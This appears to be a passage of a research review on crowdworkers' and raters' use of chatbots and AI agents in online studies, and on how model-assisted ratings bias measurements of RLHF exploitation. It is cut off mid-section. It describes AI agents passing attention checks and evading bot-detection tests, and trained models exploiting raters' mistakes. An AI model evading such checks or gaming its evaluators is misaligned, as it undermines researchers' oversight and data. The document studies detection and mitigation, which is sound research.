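A rater can pass every attention check and still submit a chatbot's judgement. In a model-assisted rating, a person takes part in the study but gets some or all of the judgement from a language model. An AI agent completes the study with no person involved. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) places the two on a continuum, because some agents hand control back to a person when they meet a test for bots. But someone who asks ChatGPT about one hard question leaves different traces from a program that fills in whole surveys, so it makes sense to count them separately.

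### Writing tasks

One of the earliest estimates of model use by crowdworkers dates from June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and got 46 different summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and on summaries that they themselves generated with ChatGPT. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%.

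Keystroke records support the classifier. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Still, 46 summaries is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the higher estimate runs from 31% to 61%.

Four to six weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) reports three estimates of the rate of language model use, calculated in different ways from the classifier's scores, which range from 33% to 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had pasted text and 9% of those from people who hadn't. If the 9% were all false alarms and the classifier made the same error with everyone, the true rate would still be about 27%.

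Both studies used summarisation partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. They show how common the use of a language model can become when the temptation is strong, so their rates are a poor guide to tasks where people only click.

Later studies of open-ended survey questions on Prolific found lower rates. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or another outside source, even though the studies tried to deter this.

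Xu and Malkin ran their five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants. The 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 19% and 71% to 91%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the platforms. But about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together, which would leave fewer than 49 independent people in the sample.

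Copying and pasting alone is weak evidence that a participant used a language model. In a pilot on Prolific by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. An earlier version of their paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), described model use as evident in up to 45% of submissions, but the published version describes the copying and pasting only as a possible sign of model use. Among the 199 people whom Xu and Malkin allowed to paste, about 61 copied or pasted at least once, but the researchers suspected only 46 of using a language model.

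### What people admit to

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on a research platform whether they used language models to help answer open-ended questions, and 34% said they did. The platform was Prolific, and the sample was about 800 people (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). About a quarter used language models sometimes, and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they used AI when the instructions were unclear. Men, college graduates and people new to Prolific were more likely to report using it.

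The 34% is the share of people who have ever done this, so the share of answers that came from a model could be much lower. The figure also depends on people answering honestly. Zhang, Xu and Alvero promised that admitting it would not affect eligibility for later studies, which probably helped. Xu and Malkin made a similar promise about pay, but all 150 of their Prolific participants denied using AI, including the few whose behaviour looked suspicious.

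A second experiment in the 2025 paper by Veselovsky and colleagues allows a rough check on self-reports. Of 720 Prolific workers who wrote summaries, 42 admitted to using ChatGPT. Strict rules based on the workers' behaviour flagged 31, only 11 of whom had admitted it. If the two methods found people independently, about 42 × 31 / 11 ≈ 118 workers, or 16%, used ChatGPT. The true figure is probably higher, because people who hide their use from one method are likely to hide it from the other too. Most of the 720 workers had been asked not to use a language model or had faced obstacles to using one.

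### Donated chat histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence because they could read what people asked ChatGPT while taking part in studies. In July and August 2026, they invited 767 Prolific workers to upload their Prolific records. These workers used ChatGPT at least once a week and had already donated their chat histories to an unrelated project. Of the 425 who uploaded their records, 408 had usable data, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

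The researchers then looked for messages that a worker had sent to ChatGPT between the start and end of a study. They found some in 12,564 submissions, or 1.8%. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT's output in these conversations had answered a question in the study or contributed materially to an answer. The model identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.3%. The lead author checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification of 88. The model can't have missed many cases, because the rate would be only 1.8% even if every overlapping conversation had been about the study.

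Assistance appeared in 1.0% of submissions, but 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. These figures are compatible because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions. Someone who gets help on one submission in 1,000 has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in that many. Only 13.5% of the workers had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions.

The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The remaining users averaged about ten each. Without those 21 people, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. If those 21 made an average number of submissions overall, they used ChatGPT on about one in eight, so even the heaviest users probably did most of their studies without it.

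Workers mostly asked ChatGPT about particular questions rather than whole studies. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the messages typically spanned 29% of the time spent on the study. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 58% with free text, with some involving both. In 55%, ChatGPT supplied something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation, and in 52% it helped with knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning.

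Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of unassisted ones. Sixty of the assisted submissions with a payment decision had conversations showing that the study prohibited AI, and researchers approved all 60.

Sehgal and colleagues found no rise in language model assistance over more than three years. Assistance was more common among people who used ChatGPT heavily, and in studies that took longer or paid more.

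They also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Other participants saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them, so nobody had to reveal which ones. The average count was higher when the list included a statement about AI use, and the difference implied a rate of 14%, which was not significantly different from 11%.

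These answers are hard to reconcile with the chat histories unless many people forgot or concealed what they had done. About 63% of respondents to a follow-up survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had ever used it for a study, the same share as among the people who donated their chat histories, that group alone would make up 43% of the sample. The donors may have been unusual, but this still suggests that self-reports can miss a lot of occasional use.

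The chat histories have gaps too. They cover one platform and one chatbot, and 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. The donors were volunteers, and people who used AI against the rules may have been reluctant to share their records. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the rate. If nobody else on Prolific used ChatGPT for studies, the rate for the whole platform would be about 0.6%. If donors got help from other services three times as often as from ChatGPT, their rate would be about 4%. The 1.0% is therefore uncertain, but only a very large amount of hidden use would bring it close to the estimates from summarisation.

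### The dispute over AI agents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, but acknowledges that there was no precise measure of how often such agents complete surveys. In 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as evidence, and argued that the contamination was real and substantial. Such an audit can't easily separate AI agents from people who paste text from chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues base their calculations on a rate of 4.4%.

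Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work confuses three things: a person who gets help with answers, an agent that completes a survey from a link a person gives it, and an agent that operates on a platform by itself. They say Westwood demonstrated only the second. To earn money on Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would also need to have a credible account history and evade checks on devices and on behaviour across many studies. They add that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their survey questions, sampling protocol or analysis.

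The distinction is useful, and the critics fairly object that other researchers cannot check the audit. But two of the five critics declare ties to Prolific. Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's work rejected the critics' reply in May 2026.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, whereas actual chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged cases were probably old-fashioned scripted bots.

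Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool to them. In testing, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. This is good evidence that it detects those five systems, but little evidence about agents designed to avoid it. Prolific's interest in the result is a reason for caution about its own low rate, but the tool found equally low rates on competing platforms, which a bias towards Prolific alone would not explain.

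*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison by university researchers that others can check. The researchers tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept five that most agents failed and almost all the people passed. The most effective was a typing test, which flagged implausibly fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

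| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

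The range of 6% to 41% can include people as well as AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues point out that people at home could fail the tests by pasting text or looking up answers, which people in a room with a research assistant would rarely do. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could also be due to chance. The tests could also miss agents. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. If such agents become much cheaper to run, their cost will no longer protect surveys.

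The estimates for platforms other than Mechanical Turk, at most 1% and as much as 20%, probably differ because of these methods. Gordon and colleagues looked for signs of an automated browser, and someone who pastes from a chatbot would not produce those signs. Their participants also had high approval ratings. Both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, and neither found strong evidence of many agents on Prolific. Mechanical Turk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its rates matter mostly for interpreting older data and for researchers who still have accounts.

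### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of model-assisted answers look less contradictory side by side.

| Study | Platform and date | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Classifier, checked against keystrokes | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) | Prolific, summer 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
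| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, 2024 | Open-ended survey questions | Self-report | 34% of people, ever |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies with open-ended questions | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey on drones | Pasting and self-report | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Survey on drones | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% of people |
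| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Prolific, July 2026 | Any study | Direct question; list of statements | 11%; 14% of people, ever |
| Sehgal and colleagues, histories | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | All recorded studies | Donated ChatGPT conversations | 1.0% of submissions; 68% of people, ever |

On Prolific, the rate of language model use is about a third for summaries, 8% or 9% for surveys with open-ended questions, and 1% for a wide mix of studies. The rate is lower when tasks involve less writing, although the methods differ too. Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over time, so timing probably doesn't explain the differences. The platform also makes a large difference, as the same survey on drones showed.

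What researchers count matters as much as the task. The donors' chat histories support both "68% of workers" and "1% of submissions". Another possible unit is the researcher. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. One such answer in a large project is enough to put a researcher among the 44, so this figure doesn't reveal how many crowdworkers use AI. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

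Detection errors can account for much of a low estimate. A false alarm occurs when a detector flags someone who had no help. The expected share of flagged people is:

share flagged = true share × share of real cases caught + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

False alarms are a serious problem for estimates on Prolific but can't explain the high rates on Mechanical Turk. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people who use a chatbot but also flags 5% of everyone else. If 1% of people use a chatbot, it flags about 5.9% of the sample (0.9% + 4.95%), and about 85% of the people it flags didn't use one. If 40% use a chatbot, it flags 39%, which is close to the true rate. If the five tests for agents caught every case and had a false alarm rate of 2.4% everywhere, the corrected figures would be 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for Mechanical Turk.

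### Ratings and preferences

Most of these methods depend on text, since classifiers analyze written answers and paste records capture only pasted text. A rater may ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and click on its choice without writing or pasting anything into the study. A study that looked only for pasted text could therefore find no assistance with ratings even if it were common.

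The chat histories don't have this weakness. About 53% of the assisted submissions included help with a choice, rating or exact answer, which is about 0.5% of all submissions. The rate for rating tasks alone is unknown, because Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many of the 712,930 submissions were rating tasks. If such tasks made up 5% of all submissions and 20% of the assisted ones, 4% of them would be assisted, four times the rate for all submissions. The published results also combine evaluation and annotation with personal questions and attitudes, so readers cannot calculate the rate for annotation.

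Xu and Malkin found indirect evidence that people who use a model for writing may still answer multiple-choice questions themselves. Only 67.4% of suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them. Many suspected users therefore probably pasted in their written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly, although the researchers could not trace where the clicks came from. In a feedback experiment, such people would probably give careless ratings of their own rather than a chatbot's.

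In some respects, raters have more reason to use a chatbot in feedback experiments than in ordinary surveys. They may have to read two long answers and check facts or follow a calculation, which a chatbot can do in seconds. A bonus for accuracy would give them another reason to use one. In the chat histories, assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and about half of the assisted submissions included help with knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. Many experiments also ask raters to explain their choice in writing, the kind of task with the highest measured rates of assistance.

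It seems reasonable to plan an experiment on Prolific assuming that 1% to 4% of raters will get help from a language model if they only have to click, and 5% to 10% if they must also write explanations. These are guesses based on other tasks. A pilot with the experiment's own questions would be better evidence.

### Paid annotators of training data

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the paid annotators who supply AI training data use language models without permission. Some have admitted to it anonymously, but their admissions can't show how common it is. Of the 100 researchers with relevant experience in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 38 had used them to help train models. The published results do not report separately what these groups observed, and they cover crowdworkers rather than the permanent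 annotation staff some developers employ.

Raters who use a language model break no rule if the project allows it, but their ratings still don't show what they would have thought alone. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences from both people and language models, included passages about using language models and searching the web. The researchers removed the passages about language models when they gave the guideline to models that labelled the same kind of data.

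It is unclear whether annotators use chatbots more or less than Prolific workers do. A company that employs its annotators can watch their screens and check their work over months, which should discourage unauthorised use. But annotators work on long, difficult tasks and see model outputs all day. In the chat histories, heavy chatbot use was one of the strongest predictors of assistance. Strict time limits on tasks would probably add to the temptation.

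A few people could also have a large effect. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. If one of them had used a language model to make every comparison, about 4% of the training data would have come from that model.

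## What model-assisted ratings do to measured exploitation

When a rater submits a chatbot's verdict, a feedback experiment partly measures which wrong answers the chatbot rates as correct. This can make RLHF look more or less harmful than it is, depending on the chatbot's mistakes and on whether raters use it equally often for both versions of the model.

### The mixture formula

Let h0 and h1 be the false positive rates of unaided ratings before and after training, and m0 and m1 the false positive rates of assisted ratings. Let c0 and c1 be the shares of ratings that are assisted. The experiment mixes the two kinds of rating:

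rate before = (1 − c0) × h0 + c0 × m0

rate after = (1 − c1) × h1 + c1 × m1

Subtracting the first line from the second and regrouping gives

measured change = (1 − c1)(h1 − h0) + c1(m1 − m0) + (c1 − c0)(m0 − h0)

The term (1 − c1)(h1 − h0) is the change in human judgement, weighted by the share of ratings that are still human. The term c1(m1 − m0) is the change in the assisted ratings, weighted by their share. The remaining term, (c1 − c0)(m0 − h0), comes from raters who judge the old model's answers themselves but use a chatbot for the new model's. It can produce a change even if training made neither people nor chatbots more likely to accept wrong answers.

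In the hypothetical cases below, unaided raters accept 40% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, so the true change is 25 percentage points. We assume that raters who use a chatbot would have judged like everyone else if they hadn't used one.

| Case | Assisted share, before and after | Assisted raters accept | Measured rates | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0% | – | 40 to 65 | 25 |
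| Chatbot hard to fool | 1% | 10 to 15 | 39.7 to 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Chatbot hard to fool | 30% | 10 to 15 | 31 to 50 | 19 |
| Chatbot hard to fool | 83.7% | 10 to 15 | 14.9 to 23.2 | 8.3 |
| Chatbot hard to fool, share rises | 10%, then 30% | 10 to 15 | 37 to 50 | 13 |
| Chatbot has the tested model's blind spots | 30% | 40 to 80 | 40 to 69.5 | 29.5 |

A 1% share, the rate in the donated chat histories, hardly matters. When the share is the same before and after, the error is the share times the difference between the two changes, c × ((m1 − m0) − (h1 − h0)). No chatbot could then shift the result by more than 1.25 points at a 1% share or 5 points at 4%. With the hard-to-fool chatbot, a 4% share lowers the result by only 0.8 points.

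A rising share of model-assisted ratings reduces the measured change more than a constant share does. If the share rises from 10% to 30%, the measured change falls to 13 points, compared with 19 if the share is 30% throughout. If the share rises from 10% to 56%, the measured change is zero. Some rise is plausible, because RLHF can make answers longer or harder to check, and workers in the chat histories used ChatGPT more often in longer studies.

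The share of assisted ratings can differ between models even when every rater judges both, since a rater can look up only the hard answers. Researchers therefore need to estimate that share separately for each model, because a single figure for the whole study would hide the difference.

### Whether the chatbot accepts the same wrong answers

Much of the research on model-assisted ratings began with a narrower concern that language models used as judges favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and by the other models. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' favouritism rose or fell with that ability. If a rater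 asks ChatGPT to judge an answer that the same underlying model wrote, the judgement could therefore be too favourable.

Summaries have no gold label, however, and a model may favour its own summaries because they are better. To separate this explanation from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Strong models mostly favoured their own answers because those answers were right. On maths problems that only one of two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Judges that wrote out long reasoning before the verdict made this mistake less often.

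A model that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at judging other models' solutions to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose the replacement too. On average, this error accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On QuALITY, the reading test from the debate studies, three judges gave their own wrong answers a 30% to 35% chance of winning against a correct one. The chances they gave other models' wrong answers were similar, within 8 percentage points.

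Whether a chatbot accepts a wrong answer because it is biased towards the model that wrote it or because the question is too hard makes little difference to a feedback experiment. But the finding suggests that the problem would remain if raters used a chatbot from a different company than the model under test.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on a legal benchmark.

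These figures allow a rough estimate of a chatbot's false positive rate. Suppose the chatbot accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one, and it incorrectly answers 40% of the questions that the tested model got wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the chatbot accepts 0.4 × 60% = 24% of the tested model's wrong answers. It accepts 35% if they agree in 87% of those cases, and only 13% if their errors are random.

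Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Assisted raters could likewise reject correct answers from a model that is better than their chatbot.

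But shared errors alone don't exaggerate the measured change, because they raise the chatbot's false positive rate both before and after training. If the chatbot accepted 60% of wrong answers from both versions of the model, a 30% share would give a measured change of 17.5 points, which understates the true change. The measured change is exaggerated only if training raises the chatbot's false positive rate more than people's, as in the last row of the table. This could happen if a language model supplied the scores used in training, or if the annotators who supplied them relied on chatbots.

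None of these studies compares a judge's verdicts on the same model before and after RLHF, so we can't tell from them which case is more common. For questions with checkable answers, an understated change seems more likely to me than an exaggerated one, since a current chatbot with the source text will probably catch more errors than a hurried rater. I see less reason to expect this for matters of taste or style.

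### How far raters follow a suggestion

Raters can overrule a chatbot they consult, but they may follow its advice even when it is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people sorted patterns of dark and light cells. For one kind of pattern, a simulated AI system always recommended the wrong category. People working alone misclassified 4% of these patterns, while people with the AI system misclassified 32% if they had received a warning about AI errors and 35% if they had not. They therefore followed the bad advice about three times in ten, even though they could see the right answer for themselves. Raters who ask for help because an answer is hard to check would probably follow bad advice more often.

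If raters copy the chatbot's verdict only some of the time, the effect is the same as if they always copied it but used a chatbot for fewer ratings. For example, using a chatbot for 30% of ratings and adopting its verdict in a third of those is equivalent to using it for 10% and always adopting its verdict. With the hard-to-fool chatbot, the measured change is then 23 points, instead of the 19 it would be if raters adopted the verdict in all of the 30%.

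People follow suggestions more readily when the task requires interpretation. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators, mostly to label quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Annotators applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data was given to 4 quotations without suggestions and 19 with them.

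The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The researchers gave these annotators the suggestions, whereas raters in a feedback experiment would have to seek them out, so the shift may differ in size there.

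Experts who use a chatbot to write gold labels could also distort measured exploitation. Suppose unaided raters accept 65 of 100 wrong answers, and the experts mistakenly label 20 of the most convincing ones as correct. If raters accepted 18 of those 20, the measured false positive rate falls from 65% to about 59% (47 of the remaining 80), because the answers that best show exploitation are no longer counted as wrong.

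### Two simulations and a correction

Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of how far AI assistance could bias research results, which point in opposite directions. They report that in the simulation by Asher and colleagues, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations falls to 0.36 when 10% of participants use AI. The mixture formula gives the same result if assisted participants show no effect, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36.

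*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* says that studies could need samples up to 30% larger to compensate for participants' use of chatbots. An effect that is 10% smaller requires a sample about 23% larger, and the rest of the increase presumably reflects added noise. Participants who used chatbots outscored the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations.

The other simulation, by Westwood and Frederick, projects that a 4.4% rate of assistance would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. The error in a single level is c × (m − h), so the assisted answers would have to be about 52 points higher than the human ones. A gap that large is possible on a question that nearly every chatbot answers the same way. The hard-to-fool chatbot in the table differs from people by almost as much after training, 15% against 65%. If it supplied 4.4% of the ratings,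 it would lower the measured rate by 2.2 points after training and 1.3 points before, so the measured change would be only 0.9 points too small.

Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood and Frederick's rate is probably too high because nothing indicates that they applied routine quality controls first. If the rate were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the two errors would shrink to 0.004 standard deviations and about half a point.

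Researchers can make a similar calculation for their own experiment by asking a few popular chatbots to judge the same outputs. This gives estimates of m0 and m1, and if the assisted share is the same for both models, the human change is

h1 − h0 = (measured change − c × (m1 − m0)) / (1 − c)

Suppose the measured change is 19 percentage points and the chatbots accept 10% of wrong answers before training and 15% after. The change among unassisted raters is then 19.1 points if 1% of ratings are model-assisted, 20.6 if 10% are, and 25 if 30% are. Reporting this range is more informative than stating that some raters may have used AI. The calculation assumes that assisted raters copy the chatbot's verdict, so it overcorrects if they often overrule it.

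### Why assisted ratings can look like better data

Raters who copy the same chatbot agree with each other whether or not it is right. This can mislead researchers, who often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 8% of GPT-4's labels were applied by all five annotators when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the labels appeared already highlighted.

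Agreement between raters can rise while accuracy falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unaided rater has a 65% chance of accepting any wrong answer, independently of the others. Two raters then agree 54.5% of the time. Now suppose 30% of raters copy a chatbot that accepts 80% of wrong answers and gives everyone the same verdict on a given answer. Agreement rises to 60.5%, but the measured false positive rate rises to 69.5%, above the true rate of 65%.

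If the chatbot accepts only 15% of wrong answers, agreement falls slightly at first, to 52.3%, because the raters who copy it disagree with everyone else. When 83.7% of raters copy it, agreement reaches 82%. By then, screening out raters who often disagree with the others would mostly remove people who did their own work.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, call a chatbot's answers "cheap signals". They take a worker almost no effort and can match each other more closely than careful judgements do. Payment schemes that reward workers for agreeing with their peers can therefore reward them for copying a chatbot.

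Raters who use different chatbots are not independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. The effective number of independent judges among n judges with correlation r is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Three chatbots with a correlation of 0.77 therefore count as about 1.2 independent judges, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. A margin of error calculated as if assisted raters were independent will be too narrow.

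A majority vote does not remove shared errors. On the Colombian law benchmark, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

### When assistance belongs in the experiment

A rater's use of a model is an error only if the target population judges without one. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) argues that researchers must specify whose thinking they are studying before they can decide when to treat AI use as part of how people normally respond. Someone who routinely checks one chatbot's answers with another is an ordinary user, and banning the second chatbot would make the experiment less realistic.

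*Skywork-Reward-V2* required annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and let them consult language models, but prohibited them from leaving the judgement entirely to a model. To test these rules, its developers trained reward models on ratings collected in three ways and compared these models with a starting model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
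|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules | 3.2 |

The three sets of examples differed slightly in quality, by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the first two rows may not mean much. The gain from the full rules is clearly larger, although the test doesn't separate the effect of language models from that of search engines. In another comparison, filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points. Together, these results are good evidence that assisted annotators can supply better training data, but they don't show whether a model trained on those annotators' ratings exploits them less.

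If a developer's annotators use a chatbot for 30% of their ratings, an experiment on what RLHF rewards should include that assistance. With the hard-to-fool chatbot, the correct figure for exploitation is 19 points, but an experiment that successfully banned chatbots would report 25. The higher figure is the correct one for a claim about whether people can catch a model's errors on their own.

Despite this argument, unplanned assistance can still do harm. Crowdworkers who secretly copy a chatbot's verdict may use a different chatbot from the developer's annotators, use it more or less often, and check its output less carefully. Allowing assistance could also lead the trained model to exploit the chatbot's mistakes. Over several rounds, a chatbot that was hard to fool at first could come to resemble the one in the last row of the first table.

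When both questions matter, researchers can randomly assign raters to work alone or with a chatbot that the study provides, and show both groups the same outputs from both models. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 40% to 65% in the unaided group and from 22% to 33% in the assisted group. These are increases of 25 and 11 points. For annotators who use a chatbot on 30% of their ratings, the formula gives an increase of 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 11 = 20.8 points. This estimate assumes that people who choose to use a chatbot judge the same way as people assigned to use one, and that the unaided group really works alone.

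## Preventing and detecting language model use by raters

An experiment on unaided human judgement needs raters who work alone. Researchers can make chatbot use less likely before and during the task, and look for signs of it afterwards. Most of these measures also burden honest raters, who may lose convenience, privacy or even pay.

### Choosing a platform

The platform probably matters most, since Xu and Malkin suspected about ten times as many participants on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. Kay (2025) showed that a bad sample is hard to repair afterwards, using 27 pairs of contradictory statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. Most pairs did on Prolific and Connect, but over 96% correlated positively on Mechanical Turk. Neither attention checks nor recruiting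 only productive workers with good reputations solved the problem.

Platforms also advertise their own protections. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises researchers twice the cost of any submission from an AI agent, paid in platform credit, but only if its own bot check rates the submission as "low authenticity". Researchers must switch on this check. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that the check misses, people who paste from a chatbot, or AI use that researchers spot by hand, so a study with no payouts could still contain all three. Prolific also warns that the check can wrongly flag people who use assistive technology.

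Researchers can also vet raters themselves by recruiting broadly for a baseline study and then inviting to the main study only those who gave high-quality data, as Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mission Possible*. This approach suits the problem because a few workers made most of the assisted submissions in the donated chat histories. The baseline task should resemble the main one, since someone who needs no help with a short survey may want help with long answers. However, honest people who do badly in the baseline study lose the chance of further work, and the sample becomes narrower.

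### Asking raters not to use a chatbot

Prolific and Mechanical Turk already prohibit workers from completing tasks with AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, so task instructions that ask workers not to use it are partly a reminder. The best evidence on the effect of such instructions comes from the second experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, in which Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of their summarising task in July 2023.

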